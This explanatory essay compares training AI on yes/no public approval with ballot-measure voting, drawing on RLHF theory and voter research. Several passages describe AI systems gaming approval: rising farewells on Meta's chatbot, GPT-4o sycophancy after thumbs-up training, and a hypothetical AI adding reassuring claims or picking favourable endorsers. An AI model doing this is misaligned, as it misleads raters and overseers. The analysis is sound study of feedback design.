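# Can yes/no approval from the public steer an AI that proposes complex actions?

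## What does it mean to train an AI on yes/no approval from the public?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training an AI model to score well on human judgements of its output. Usually, people see two answers from the model and pick the better one. In a simpler form, they give binary approval, which is a yes or no to one proposal, with no ranking, grade or reason. Binary approval takes a second to give, so a developer could collect it from a very large number of lay raters, who have no expertise in the matter they judge. Some of the proposals may be complex actions, meaning that a lay rater cannot work out their consequences in the time available.

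Citizens do something similar when they vote on ballot measures, which are proposed laws or policies that the public accepts or rejects directly. Political scientists have studied for decades how these voters decide and what mistakes they make. Their findings are relevant to what an AI system would learn from mass approval, to the extent that the two situations are alike.

### The training loop

Suppose a city wants an AI system to plan the upkeep of its water network. The system receives a description of the network (the context, x) and proposes closing one pumping station for six weeks and sending the supply through an older main (the action, y). The developer shows a summary of the plan to several hundred residents, and 62% of them answer yes.

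Training may involve millions of proposals, far too many to put to residents one at a time. So the developer uses the votes to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how people would vote on a proposal they have never seen. It produces a number r for each proposal, and a standard formula turns that number into a probability:

P(yes) = sigmoid(r) = 1 / (1 + exp(−r))

Solving the formula for r gives the log-odds of a yes, ln(P / (1 − P)). Approval of 50% gives r = 0, 62% gives 0.49 and 90% gives 2.2. Training penalizes the reward model by −ln P for every yes in the data and −ln(1 − P) for every no. For a single proposal, the average penalty is smallest when the predicted probability equals the share of raters who said yes. More raters therefore help estimate the 62% more precisely, but they do not change what it measures. If half of the yes votes came from a misunderstanding,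 the reward model learns to predict those votes too.

In the last stage the developer trains the system itself to propose actions with a higher r, while holding it near its starting behaviour. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual objective:

maximise: average r(x, y) − β × KL(new policy, old policy)

A policy here is the set of probabilities with which the system proposes each action in a given context. The KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is accurate only for proposals like those it learned from, and because without the penalty the system tends to end up giving a single high-scoring answer.

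The objective has an exact solution:

new policy(y | x) = old policy(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof divides the objective by −β and rearranges it into the KL divergence between the new policy and the right-hand side of the formula, minus ln Z(x). Since ln Z(x) does not depend on the new policy, only the KL divergence matters, and it reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. Real training runs move towards this optimum but stop short of it.

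### How a small lead in approval grows

Suppose the system starts out equally likely to propose two actions, and raters approve the first 62% of the time and the second 50% of the time. The odds of a yes are 0.62/0.38, or 1.63, for the first and 1 for the second. Since r is the logarithm of the odds, exp(r/β) is the odds raised to the power 1/β. With β = 0.5, the first action becomes 1.63 squared, or about 2.7, times as likely as the second. With β = 0.1, the exponent is 10 and the ratio is about 134, so the system would propose the first action more than 99% of the time.

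Rafailov and colleagues used both values of β, 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising text. With β at 0.1, even a lead of 52% to 50% makes an action 2.2 times as likely. If an action with the 62% approval rate originally made up 1% of the system's proposals, and an alternative with 50% approval made up the other 99%, training at that value would raise the action's share to 57%.

The main reason to care about modest biases in lay judgement is that they shift an AI's behaviour every time it is trained on approval, whereas a two-point bias changes an election result only when the vote is close. A lead in approval has the same effect on training whether it comes from a better plan or a more soothing summary.

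Meta has run a version of this loop on a commercial product. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot whose users could press on a reply to add a heart. The team trained a reward model to predict hearts from a million replies, labelled 1 if they had received a heart and 0 if not. They then used its predictions to train a language model, with a KL penalty and separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the most strongly optimised version collected 28% more hearts than the baseline. The share of its replies containing the word "bye" also rose from 0.72% to 2.8% after training. In the training data, replies with that word were twice as likely as average to receive a heart.

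However, Meta's labels were not quite yes/no approval. Only about one reply in a thousand received a heart, and nearly all the zeros mean just that the user didn't click. That user may have disliked the reply, been indifferent to it or never noticed the button.

### Approving one proposal and comparing two

The more common kind of RLHF data comes from comparisons. The standard model of these, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, is

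P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b))

The predicted choice depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding five to both doesn't change it, so a comparison shows which plan people prefer but not whether they would accept either. Binary approval does show this, because a score of zero always means 50% approval.

The last stage of the loop discards this information. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every score within a context leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Suppose the water system has only two plans to offer, and 30% of residents approve the first while 20% approve the second. With β = 0.1, the first becomes about 219 times as likely as the second, and the system keeps proposing a plan that 70% of residents reject. On a ballot, both plans would fail and the status quo would continue. A developer who wants the same protection has to add it,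 for instance by including "do nothing" among the actions or by refusing to carry out any plan below a set level of approval.

A yes depends partly on the proposal and partly on things like the subject, the rater's mood and how generous that rater is in general. When one person compares two plans for the same problem, much of the effect of these other things cancels out. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) models this mathematically by adding to every score a disturbance that depends on the context but not on the action. Learning from differences within a context removes the disturbance entirely, but it can also make the estimates noisier. For the linear models the paper studies, neither learning from scores nor learning from differences is always better.

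Raters may find a single yes/no question easier than a comparison. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for generated video, reports that people who must choose between two items of similar quality break ties arbitrarily. It also reports that an earlier project, which split the judgement into a checklist of yes/no questions, reached about 89% agreement. That figure comes from narrow questions about visual material, and raters who agree can still all be wrong.

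Some methods skip the reward model and learn directly from binary labels. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) names two as representative. The first, *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), bases its loss function on prospect theory, which the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky developed to describe how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. Training makes outputs that people marked as desirable more probable and undesirable ones less probable, with a separate weight for each kind. On models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat a leading method that needs people to compare outputs.

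The second is Binary Classifier Optimization. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, train the model as a yes/no classifier whose log-odds are the reward, and they prove why this works:

−ln sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)) < −ln sigmoid(r(a)) − ln sigmoid(−r(b))

Here a is an output with a thumbs-up and b is one with a thumbs-down. The left side is the loss for a comparison and the right side is the loss for two separate labels, so lowering the right side also forces the left side down. A model that learns to score approved outputs above zero and rejected ones below zero therefore also learns to rank approved outputs above rejected ones.

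Jung and colleagues warn that approval data from real users can mix up the quality of an answer with the type of request. If a chatbot writes well and codes badly, its thumbs-up labels will come mostly from writing requests and its thumbs-down labels from coding requests, and a naive training method will confuse the two. They correct for this by reweighting the thumbs-down examples so that the mix of requests matches that of the thumbs-up examples. Their tests simulated thumbs by dividing existing quality scores into high and low. The results show that one bit per output can be enough to learn from, but the tests did not examine whether members of the public can judge complex proposals soundly. The signal is already in commercial use. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training of its GPT-4o model in an April 2025 update, which it began to withdraw within three days, according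 to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

### How a ballot measure works

Voters can accept or reject the text of a ballot measure but cannot amend it. Ballotpedia's *Initiative and referendum* lists 26 U.S. states with a statewide process that lets citizens collect signatures to propose a law or challenge one the legislature has passed. Legislatures can also refer measures to voters, and in 49 states they must do so to change the state constitution (Ballotpedia, *List of ballot measures by year*). In even-numbered years from 2010 to 2024, voters faced an average of 161 statewide measures, of which 53 began as petitions and 108 came by referral (Ballotpedia, 2025). Treisman (2026), in *Where voters stand on state ballot measures*, reported 146 measures in the 2026 midterm cycle, on subjects from abortion and guns to wealth taxes and redistricting.

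California's election of 3 November 2026 shows how measures reach voters. County officials first had to verify the signatures on each petition. Under the California Secretary of State's published rules, an eligible initiative then qualified 131 days before the election, unless its backers withdrew it in time. The state gave every measure a number, an official title and summary, and a short label for the ballot. Johnson's memorandum to county election officials, *General Election* (2026), had these labels attached, which list supporters and opponents. The state also mails a guide to every voting household, and members of the public can submit arguments to be printed in it. Counties had to start mailing ballots by 5 October, according to the California Secretary of State's *Official Voter Information Guide* (2026), so people had about four weeks to consider their ballots.

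The campaigns for and against the 14 propositions spent nearly $1 billion, the most ever for state measures, according to Ceres Courier's *How the state voted on 14 propositions*. Some of the propositions affected each other. Proposition 40 was a tax on billionaires, and Proposition 41 required audits of programmes that new taxes pay for. CIPC, an immigrant advocacy group, wrote in its *2026 Voter Guide* (2026) that Proposition 41 "cancels out" the tax. If CIPC was right, someone who liked the sound of both could have voted yes twice and undone one vote with the other.

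A simple majority usually decides a ballot initiative, but *Initiative Process 101*, an older guide from the National Conference of State Legislatures, lists several exceptions. Nevada requires a majority at two general elections in a row before an initiative can amend the constitution. Wyoming requires a majority of everyone who voted in the general election, so leaving the question blank in effect counts as a no, much as silence did in Meta's data.

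### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

In both settings, people without special training can answer only yes or no to a text too complicated for them to analyse fully. Somebody else wrote the text and chose which version to put forward. People give no reasons for their answers, so neither a legislature nor a reward model can distinguish a yes based on careful reading from one based on a pleasant title.

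Voters and raters judge under very different circumstances. Voters live under the laws they pass, while raters often have no such stake. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that the people an AI system affects are typically not the ones who label its data. Voters also have weeks to decide, during which opponents with money look for flaws in the measure and advertise them. A rater may judge dozens of items in an hour, with no opposing campaign to point out their flaws.

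A ballot measure only has to clear a threshold, and a landslide has the same legal force as a narrow win. In training, every additional point of approval counts, so the AI is still pushed to please people after it has majority approval. Campaigners do reword their proposals after a defeat, but slowly, while an AI developer repeatedly adjusts the proposer itself based on the answers it received. Han and colleagues ran about 10,000 update steps with 128 examples in each, or more than a million examples in total. In that phase, a reward model stood in for the public, so a forecast of approval replaced the vote, which doesn't happen in elections. The reward model's average score had closely tracked the real rate of hearts, with a correlation of 0.95, across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them directly optimised for hearts.

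Because of these differences, evidence of voters' mistakes applies to AI training more readily than evidence of their successes. If voters go wrong despite a month of preparation and a noisy public argument, there is little reason to expect better from a hurried rater who has neither. When voters do well, the cause may be something the campaign supplied, such as a list of who supports the measure, in which case the result carries over only if the developer supplies an equivalent. Raters could still do better than voters, because campaigns also mislead people, and a developer, unlike an election official, can draw raters at random or pay them to spend longer on each item.

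### Three standards of a good verdict

The reward is the predicted share of people who approve, whether or not their approval is wise. Whether that share should steer an AI depends on what makes a verdict good. Researchers use three standards for this, and the same vote can pass one and fail another.

By the first standard, a good vote is consistent, meaning that it matches the policy preference the voter has stated. For example, a resident who cares more about low water bills than about brief interruptions votes consistently if she approves the pumping-station plan because it is cheaper. The standard is easy to apply, since a survey can cover both the preference and the vote, and it doesn't impose anyone else's values on the voter. But it doesn't catch factual mistakes, so her vote still counts as consistent if she has never heard that the older main burst twice last year.

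The second standard is what she would choose if she had the same values but were informed. If learning about the burst main would change her vote from yes to no, her actual vote fails this standard. Nobody can observe how an uninformed person would vote if informed, so researchers have to estimate it, for example by giving facts to a random half of a sample or by comparing people who are alike except in what they know. The result depends on which facts the researchers think are relevant.

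The third standard checks the verdict against a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the voter, such as whether the taps kept running, the code worked, or the answer was correct. Only this standard can show that a fully informed public was wrong, and it suits AI training well where such a measure exists.

For many complex actions, expert opinion is the closest thing to a measure, and experts can disagree badly. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to use a shared rubric to rate 360 AI replies to fictional mental health messages written by the research team. Agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the rating factors, on a scale where 1 is perfect and researchers commonly treat 0.40 as the minimum acceptable value. The psychiatrists differed most over suicide and self-harm. In interviews, each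 explained their ratings with a coherent clinical philosophy. One put safety first, while another prioritized keeping the patient engaged. Three people in one specialty can't show how common such disagreements are. But when experts are this divided, a public majority that seems to disagree with expert opinion may disagree with only one of the experts.

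## Can voters who know little about a measure vote as if they were informed?

A voter who has not read a ballot measure may still know who supports or opposes it. If a group whose aims she shares supports the measure, or a company she distrusts is funding the campaign against it, she may vote as she would have after studying the text. A cue used in place of detailed knowledge is called an information shortcut. Where shortcuts work, uninformed voters can meet the second standard and vote as they would have if informed.

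### Five rival insurance measures

By 1988 car insurance in California was expensive and prices were rising fast, but the state legislature was deadlocked over what to do. Five competing initiatives appeared on that year's ballot. Proposition 104 would have introduced no-fault insurance, under which each driver's own insurer pays for injuries, whoever caused the crash. Propositions 100 and 103 offered discounts to good drivers. Propositions 101, 104 and 106 capped lawyers' fees as a share of the settlement. Only Proposition 103 banned redlining, the practice of refusing cover or charging more in certain neighbourhoods.

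These measures were hard to judge. They overlapped, neither major party had one of its own, and the campaigns spent more than $80 million. More than $65 million of that came from the insurance industry, which gave money to organisations that looked like consumer groups. Trial lawyers spent about $15 million and consumer activists about $2 million.

Ralph Nader, a famous consumer advocate, sided with the activists and backed Proposition 103, which would have cut all insurance rates by 20%. In a poll that October, 70% of voters had a favourable impression of him and 17% an unfavourable one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nader's Proposal Is Sole Insurance Plan Favored*. Republicans liked him by 60% to 28% but split over his proposition, so even a popular endorser did not persuade everyone.

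Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, used an exit poll in Los Angeles to study how voters handled these five measures. He asked voters how they had voted, which measures contained which policies, and what position the insurance industry had taken on each. The best-informed group knew a good deal about the contents and the industry's position. A second group knew little about the contents but knew the industry's position, and a third knew neither.

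The second group voted almost exactly like the first, best-informed group, with support differing by 0 to 2.4 percentage points across the five measures. The third group's support differed from the best-informed group's by between 8 points, on Proposition 101, and 49 points, on Proposition 103. Lupia concluded that the shortcut had let badly informed voters emulate relatively well-informed ones.

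Lupia's article became a standard reply to anyone who doubted that ordinary people could make laws. Burnett and McCubbins (2013) count almost 1,000 articles and books that cite it. In *When Common Wisdom Is Neither Common Nor Wisdom*, they complain that readers have taken Lupia's article as proof that voters routinely make up for ignorance by following endorsements. Lupia had warned that cues do not always make up for ignorance.

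### A flaw in the knowledge score

Lupia measured knowledge with four questions. Each named a policy, such as no-fault insurance, and asked which of the five propositions would introduce it. Respondents could tick as many propositions as they liked, or tick "don't know". Lupia scored the answers as twenty separate judgements, one for each pairing of a policy with a proposition. A tick was correct for seven pairings and a blank for the other thirteen. Anyone who scored ten or more counted as highly knowledgeable.

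The problem is that a blank can mean "I know this measure doesn't do that" or "I have no idea", and the score counted both as knowledge. On the no-fault question, respondents who ticked only Proposition 104 earned all five points. Those who ticked one wrong proposition instead still earned three points for boxes they left empty, while those who admitted to not knowing earned none. A respondent who skipped all four questions would have scored 13, enough to be classed as highly knowledgeable.

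Voters could also count as highly knowledgeable by guessing. The most common pattern in the data was one tick per question. A person who placed those four ticks at random would score below ten only by missing all four, so they had an 85% chance of counting as highly knowledgeable. Some of the voters Lupia used as his benchmark may therefore have known no more than the voters he compared with them, which would make the two groups look alike whether or not the shortcut worked.

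A reanalysis of Lupia's original data, written for the article's 25th anniversary, replaced the score with a stricter one. The new score added a point for each correct tick, subtracted one for each wrong tick and ignored blanks. Respondents with at least two points counted as highly knowledgeable, and a person making plausible guesses had about a 5% chance of scoring that high. The change moved about a fifth of respondents from the high-knowledge group to the low-knowledge group, and fewer than a tenth in the other direction. The reanalysis also reported a fourth group that Lupia had left out, people who knew what the measures contained but not the industry's position.

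The table shows, in percentage points, how far each group's support for a measure differed from that of voters who knew both its contents and the industry's position.

| Group | Prop. 100 | Prop. 101 | Prop. 103 | Prop. 104 | Prop. 106 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original score** | | | | | |
| Low knowledge, knew industry's position | 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| High knowledge, did not know it | 20.0 | 5.6 | 12.9 | 8.7 | 26.4 |
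| Low knowledge, did not know it | 27.8 | 7.7 | 49.4 | 17.8 | 34.8 |
| **Corrected score** | | | | | |
| Low knowledge, knew industry's position | 8.4 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 6.4 | 8.4 |
| High knowledge, did not know it | 22.1 | 8.0 | 9.7 | 10.2 | 29.2 |
| Low knowledge, did not know it | 31.5 | 11.1 | 35.8 | 17.8 | 35.2 |

With the corrected score, the near-perfect match disappears, but low-knowledge voters who knew the industry's position were still closer to the best-informed group (3 to 8 points away) than low-knowledge voters who did not (11 to 36 points away).

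On every measure, the fourth group, who knew the contents but not the industry's position, voted less like the best-informed group than people who knew only the position did. This suggests that the shortcut mattered more than the facts. The finding is a little less stable than the main one, because raising the bar for high knowledge from two points to three reverses the order on Proposition 103, though not on the other four.

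Even the corrected figures don't show how good the votes were. The "informed" voters knew that Proposition 104 contained no-fault insurance, but they may not have known whether no-fault insurance would lower their premiums, so they may have fallen well short of the second standard. Voters who learned the industry's position may also have wanted different things from an insurance law than those who didn't, or followed the news more closely, and either difference could account for part of the gap.

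The study also compares groups rather than individuals. Two groups can show the same level of support even if many people in each vote against their own interests, as long as the mistaken yes votes and mistaken no votes balance. For training an AI on approval, the group figure is what matters, so a shortcut that brings the share of yes votes close to what it would be among informed voters would improve the training signal even if it did little for some raters.

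### A measure on which neither facts nor cues seemed to help

Lupia's comparison assumes that people who know more are better at voting for what they want. *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy* (Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins, 2010) tested that assumption by asking voters what they wanted as well as what they knew. It studied California's Proposition 7 of November 2008, which would have required utilities to generate half of their electricity from renewable sources by 2025. Supporters spent almost $10 million, most of it from one wealthy backer. Opponents, led by the electricity companies, spent almost $30 million.

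Student volunteers approached every other voter leaving 13 polling places in San Diego. Of the 2,053 people they approached, 1,002 completed the ten-minute interview. Near the start, the interviewers asked whether people favoured a substantial increase in renewable power "even if it means higher electricity rates". About eight minutes later, after questions on other subjects, they asked how people had voted on Proposition 7. A vote counted as consistent if the person favoured more renewable power and voted yes, or opposed it and voted no.

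Three further questions measured knowledge. Two were about facts, namely the percentage of renewable power the measure required and whether it limited increases in customers' bills (it did not). The third was about a shortcut, the position of the electricity companies. The required percentage was printed on the ballot respondents had just filled in, but more than a third of voters got none of the three answers right, and only 2.4% got them all.

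Overall, 26.4% of respondents voted against their stated preference. The rate was 35.7% among those who favoured renewable power and 12.5% among those who opposed it. Burnett and colleagues attribute this gap partly to a "defensive no", the habit of rejecting a measure that seems too complicated.

Neither the facts nor the shortcut detectably changed people's chance of casting a consistent vote. Burnett and colleagues estimated that chance for each combination of the three pieces of knowledge, using the 717 respondents who had answered all the relevant questions and holding age, income, education, party, ideology and general political knowledge constant. Among people who favoured renewable power, the estimate was 62% for those who knew all three things and 36% for those who knew the two facts but not the companies' position. The margins of error were so wide that these estimates did not differ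 statistically from each other or from the estimate for people who knew none of the three.

Those margins weaken the finding. No more than about two dozen people in the survey knew all three answers, so the study could easily have missed a useful effect. Respondents may also have used a fact or an endorsement to decide weeks earlier, then forgotten it by the time of the interview. The study does establish that knowing the companies' position did not have the large, obvious benefit it had seemed to have in the insurance elections.

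A more basic objection is that some of the inconsistent votes may have been good ones. Burnett and colleagues acknowledge that Proposition 7 may have been poor policy, and that people who wanted more renewable power may have rejected it because they understood it. If so, the 64% of renewable-power supporters who voted yes were the ones who made a mistake. Consistent with this reading, people with more education and more general political knowledge were more likely to vote no. A voter could also accept somewhat higher bills for clean power but object to a measure that put no limit on the increase. The opening question could not distinguish between these views, so her vote counts as an error by the first standard.

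Results from studies of other measures fall somewhere between those of the two exit polls. One study covered two social measures on the same 2008 ballot, Proposition 4 on notifying parents before a minor has an abortion and Proposition 8 on same-sex marriage. It found that voters did not use cues universally and that factual information had a limited effect on their decisions. Many voters had probably settled their views on these subjects long before the campaign, so endorsements would have added little.

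Burnett and McCubbins examined three measures from 2012: a constitutional amendment on marriage in North Carolina, and changes to legislative term limits and tobacco tax in California. They tested whether endorsements from politicians and prominent groups affected particular kinds of voters. Seven of the fifteen tests showed a significant effect, while chance alone would produce about one significant result at the usual threshold. Endorsements therefore mattered to some voters, changing the probability of a yes vote by as much as 50%.

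### When an endorsement is worth following

Even professionals routinely rely on other people's judgement. Legislators face hundreds or thousands of bills and use shortcuts to decide most of them, as Lupia (2004) points out in *Models from The Democratic Dilemma*, slides based on a book he wrote with Mathew McCubbins. Boudreau (2016), who reviews the theory of political endorsements, explains that people rely on others because learning about politics often takes an ordinary citizen more effort than it is worth, though it is difficult to choose whom to follow.

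Lupia and McCubbins analysed this problem as a game between a speaker and a listener. The listener must choose between two options, such as a new law and the status quo, and does not know which is better for her. The speaker tells her that the new law is "better" or "worse", but may be lying. The speaker knows the answer with probability k and wants the same outcome as the listener with probability c, but she is unsure whether either is true.

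In the simplest case, the listener starts out thinking that the law is equally likely to help or harm her, by the same amount. A speaker who knows the answer and shares her interests tells the truth. One who knows the answer but has opposed interests lies. One who doesn't know is right half the time. The chance that the advice is right is therefore

P(right) = k × c + (1 − k) × ½ = ½ + k × (c − ½)

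With k = 0.8 and c = 0.9, the advice is right 82% of the time. If c falls to 0.5, it is right half the time, however much the speaker knows. If k is zero, it is also right half the time, even if the speaker shares the listener's interests. Lupia proves for the general game that, when nothing outside the conversation restrains the speaker, the advice can inform the listener only if c is greater than one half and k is greater than zero.

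A listener can't learn from a known opponent just by doing the reverse of what he advises, because an opponent who expected this would change his advice and lose nothing by doing so. Such a speaker is informative only if something makes lying difficult or penalizes it, and the model includes three such forces.

The first force is a penalty for false statements, such as the punishment for perjury. If the penalty is larger than the speaker's gain from lying, honesty is his better choice, whatever outcome he wants. The second is verification. If the listener receives the truth in place of the speaker's statement with probability v, then even advice from a well-informed opponent who lies whenever he can is right with probability v, and it is worth following once v exceeds one half. The third is costly effort. When a speaker has to pay to be heard, the payment shows that the outcome matters to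 him.

Costly effort helps explain why the insurance industry's position was so useful to voters in 1988, even though many drivers saw its interests as opposed to theirs. To mislead voters by pretending to favour a measure that would hurt it, an insurer would have had to fund the campaign for that measure. Its spending therefore showed its real position, and a driver who knew that position could draw her own conclusions. It was cheaper for the industry to hide behind groups with friendly names, which removed the cue.

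Lupia and McCubbins tested the theory in a laboratory with coin tosses. An adviser first said "heads" or "tails", and then one participant predicted the toss, earning a dollar if correct. Hidden die rolls determined whether the adviser knew the result and whether the adviser earned money when the participant was right or when the participant was wrong. In some trials the researchers added a penalty for lying, a chance of verification or a charge for speaking. Lupia reports that people could choose competently without details in a range of such settings. The experiment shows that people can reason well about an adviser's incentives when the rules are clear, but voters usually have to guess at those incentives.

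In a telephone survey that came closer to ordinary politics, researchers asked 1,464 people whether spending money on more prisons was a good idea. One fifth of respondents heard only the question. The others first heard that a well-known talk show host, either the conservative Rush Limbaugh or the liberal Phil Donahue, supported or opposed the spending. Respondents also said how much they thought the host knew about the subject and how often they agreed with him. Lupia concludes that these two perceptions, more than ideology itself, determined whether a host was persuasive.

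A listener can be persuaded by a speaker she believes is knowledgeable and on her side, but to decide well she also needs those beliefs to be correct. If they are wrong, she will follow bad advice as readily as good. An earlier dissertation, *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes* (Lupia, 1991), concludes that when voters lack full information, an election's result matches what an informed majority would want only if voters have enough opportunities to take cues from credible participants. Without certain kinds of information, perfectly rational voters can choose the option that is worst for them.

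Burnett and McCubbins add that an endorsement helps only if voters can understand it easily and get it with almost no effort. It also has no effect on people who are already sure of their choice or who believe they can decide without help. This last condition could matter a great deal for lay raters, since a fluent summary may make them feel they understand a plan well enough to judge it without help.

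### Which cues do AI raters have?

A rater who judges the plan to close a pumping station has only the summary on the screen, unless the developer adds something, while a voter has the ballot label and the campaign. No union, business group or residents' association has taken a position on the plan, so the remaining cues are features of the text, such as its length, its layout, how confident it sounds and whether it cites sources. Approval data can reflect such features, as with the word "bye" on Meta's chatbot.

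Citations are a more interesting cue because they seem to bring in outside authorities. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) measured how citations affected people's preferences between pairs of AI answers to scientific questions. Their larger dataset, SciArena, has 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers, and the smaller has 169 by 31 people with doctoral-level training. In both, the judges could look up the cited sources.

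The analysis estimated how much an increase of one standard deviation in each feature, roughly a typical difference between two answers, changed an answer's chance of winning when the other features were held constant. In SciArena, citing a wider variety of sources raised that chance by 1.8 percentage points, while including more citations lowered it by 3.5 points. Length, a well-known source of bias in preference data, had a small effect that was not statistically significant. In the smaller dataset, the judges again preferred varied but fewer citations, and they penalised answers whose in-text citations did not match the reference list.

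So experts who can check sources give citations only modest weight, and they notice when something is wrong with them. Lay raters may not do the same, because someone who can't follow a technical paper gains little from a link to it and may take the mere presence of a reference as a sign of quality. The study also doesn't measure whether the winning answers were more accurate, so a preference for varied sources could be a sound judgement about research or a reaction to appearances.

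Hou and colleagues also gave the same comparisons to four AI models. Many developers now use such models as judges in place of people. Although the models could not look up the sources, variety of citations raised an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 points, about three to four times the effect on the human experts. Two of the models, Gemma and Qwen, also strongly favoured longer answers. Adding an instruction meant to counter the length bias left at least 97% of the models' decisions unchanged. A developer who replaces human raters with a model to save money may therefore get a judge that relies more on some surface cues and is less able to check them.

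In Lupia and McCubbins's game, all these cues come from a single speaker, the AI that made the proposal. It may know a great deal, so k can be high. It is an open question whether the AI shares the rater's interests, since training is largely supposed to bring that about. The AI can produce confident wording and tidy headings with almost no effort, even for a bad plan. Citations are a partial exception because a rater can sometimes check them, but a citation that nobody looks up is as easy to produce as a confident tone.

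### Why an outsider's cue is worth more

Suppose that 60% of the water system's plans are sound, and that the AI ends every summary by saying that engineers consider the plan safe. Because this sentence appears whether or not the plan is sound, a rater who reads it should still put the chance that the plan is sound at 60%. If the sentence reassures her into approving more plans, her judgement has become worse, and training would reward the AI for continuing to write it.

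Now suppose that an association of residents on the affected streets reviews each plan. It supports 80% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, its support raises the chance that a plan is sound from 60% to 86%:

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.86

If the association withholds its support, the chance drops to 27%. Either way, the rater learns something without reading the engineering. The cue is useful because the association's decision depends on the quality of the plan, and the AI doesn't control that decision.

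An outsider does not have to be neutral to be useful, as long as the rater knows what its interests are. For example, a contractor that earns money from any plan involving new pipes might support 98% of the sound plans of this kind and 70% of the unsound ones. Its support would raise the chance that a plan is sound only from 60% to 68%, but its opposition would lower that chance from 60% to 9%, because a company that speaks against its own income probably has a reason.

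A rater who didn't know about the contractor's income would misread both messages. She would trust its support too much, just as a Californian in 1988 might have trusted an advertisement from a consumer group without knowing that insurers had paid for it. An endorsement on a rating screen is therefore of limited use unless the rater can see who the endorser is and what it stands to gain. It would be useless if the AI could choose which endorsers to display, because the AI could then show each plan's supporters and leave out its opponents.

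## What do people do when a proposal is too complex to judge?

A voter who can't understand a ballot measure can vote no, leave the decision to others, or follow a recommendation. These responses affect the share of yes votes differently, so complexity's effect on approval depends on how common each one is.

Bowler reports in *Information availability and information use in ballot proposition contests* that 67% of California voters surveyed in 2010 thought the wording of initiatives was too complicated. But when pollsters read out descriptions of 34 measures between 2000 and 2012, only a little over 14% of people, on average, said they didn't know how they would vote. After the 2010 election, only 2% gave endorsements as the reason for a vote. Bowler concludes that most voters can decide from the ballot text without needing cues such as endorsements. However, people may follow a cue without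 reporting it, and someone who answers a confusing question hasn't necessarily understood it.

### The defensive no

Voters who cast a defensive no on a measure they can't follow at least know the status quo they are keeping. In *Demanding Choices* (1998), Bowler and Donovan found that voters were more inclined to reject measures when the ballot contained more of them. A defensive no may involve very little thought. Samuelson and Zeckhauser argued in 1988 that people who find their present situation tolerable may not bother to work out whether a change would benefit them.

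In *Complex Ballot Propositions, Individual Voting Behavior, and Status quo Bias*, Hessami and Resnjanskij (2018) tested whether complexity has this effect in 223 Swiss federal referendums from 1981 to 2010. Before each vote, the Swiss government has to send every voter a short, objective booklet about the measures. Hessami and Resnjanskij measured complexity by counting the words each booklet used to describe a measure and the arguments on both sides, assuming that complicated measures take longer to explain. The median was about 1,500 words, the 10th percentile was 937, and the 90th was 2,346.

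The researchers combined these counts with telephone surveys after each referendum, in which they asked 700 to 1,000 eligible voters whether and how they had voted. Complexity can change who votes as well as how they vote, so analysing only those who voted would give a misleading answer. The researchers therefore used a selection model with two linked equations. The first predicts whether a person votes, based partly on the total length of the explanations for everything on that day's ballot. The second predicts whether the person favours a particular measure, based partly on the length of its own explanation. Both account for characteristics such as age, education and knowledge of the measure.

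The model also estimates a correlation of about 0.4 between the unexplained parts of the two decisions. People who were more likely to vote than their characteristics would suggest were also more likely to favour the measure.

Hessami and Resnjanskij then used the model to predict what would happen if every measure and every ballot moved from the 10th to the 90th percentile of complexity. The added complexity directly cut approval by 11.8 percentage points. Turnout fell by 21.6 points, which raised approval by 6.1 points because opponents dropped out at a higher rate than supporters. Overall, approval fell by 5.6 points, enough to defeat another 27 of the 223 measures, or 12%. Without the change in turnout, complexity would have defeated 54.

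Complexity, judged by the length of the booklet, had a similar effect on people who had used the booklet and people who hadn't. This suggests that the effect came from something about the measure itself, not just from a long booklet putting people off. Hessami and Resnjanskij also assessed complexity using voters' own reports. People who found it hard to imagine how a result would affect them were 4.7 points more likely to reject the measure and 11.5 points less likely to vote.

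### Are the extra no votes mistakes?

Status quo bias means rejecting change more often than one's own preferences would justify. The Swiss data show that people reject complex measures more often, but not how the same people would have voted if they had understood them. Complex measures may be more drastic or contain more hidden defects, and someone who can't assess a change that would be hard to reverse has a good reason to refuse it. So it's unclear whether status quo bias explains the Swiss results, or why supporters of renewable power rejected California's Proposition 7.

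Differences by education provide some evidence of bias. Graduates were more likely than other voters to accept a measure, and the gap was under 3 points for simple measures but about 8 for complex ones. If complex measures were just worse, graduates, who are best equipped to notice, should have turned against them at least as strongly as other voters. But graduates may also want different things from complex laws, so this evidence is only suggestive.

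Alternatively, complexity may make people's estimates less accurate without making them more cautious. Eichenberger and Serna argued in 1996 that even random errors can reduce support for a good proposal. Suppose a measure would benefit every voter by one unit, and voters' estimates of the benefit have random errors with a standard deviation of one unit. About 84% will see a benefit and vote yes. If complexity raises the standard deviation to four units, only about 60% will. Voters who overestimate the benefit don't offset those who underestimate it, because they would have voted yes anyway.

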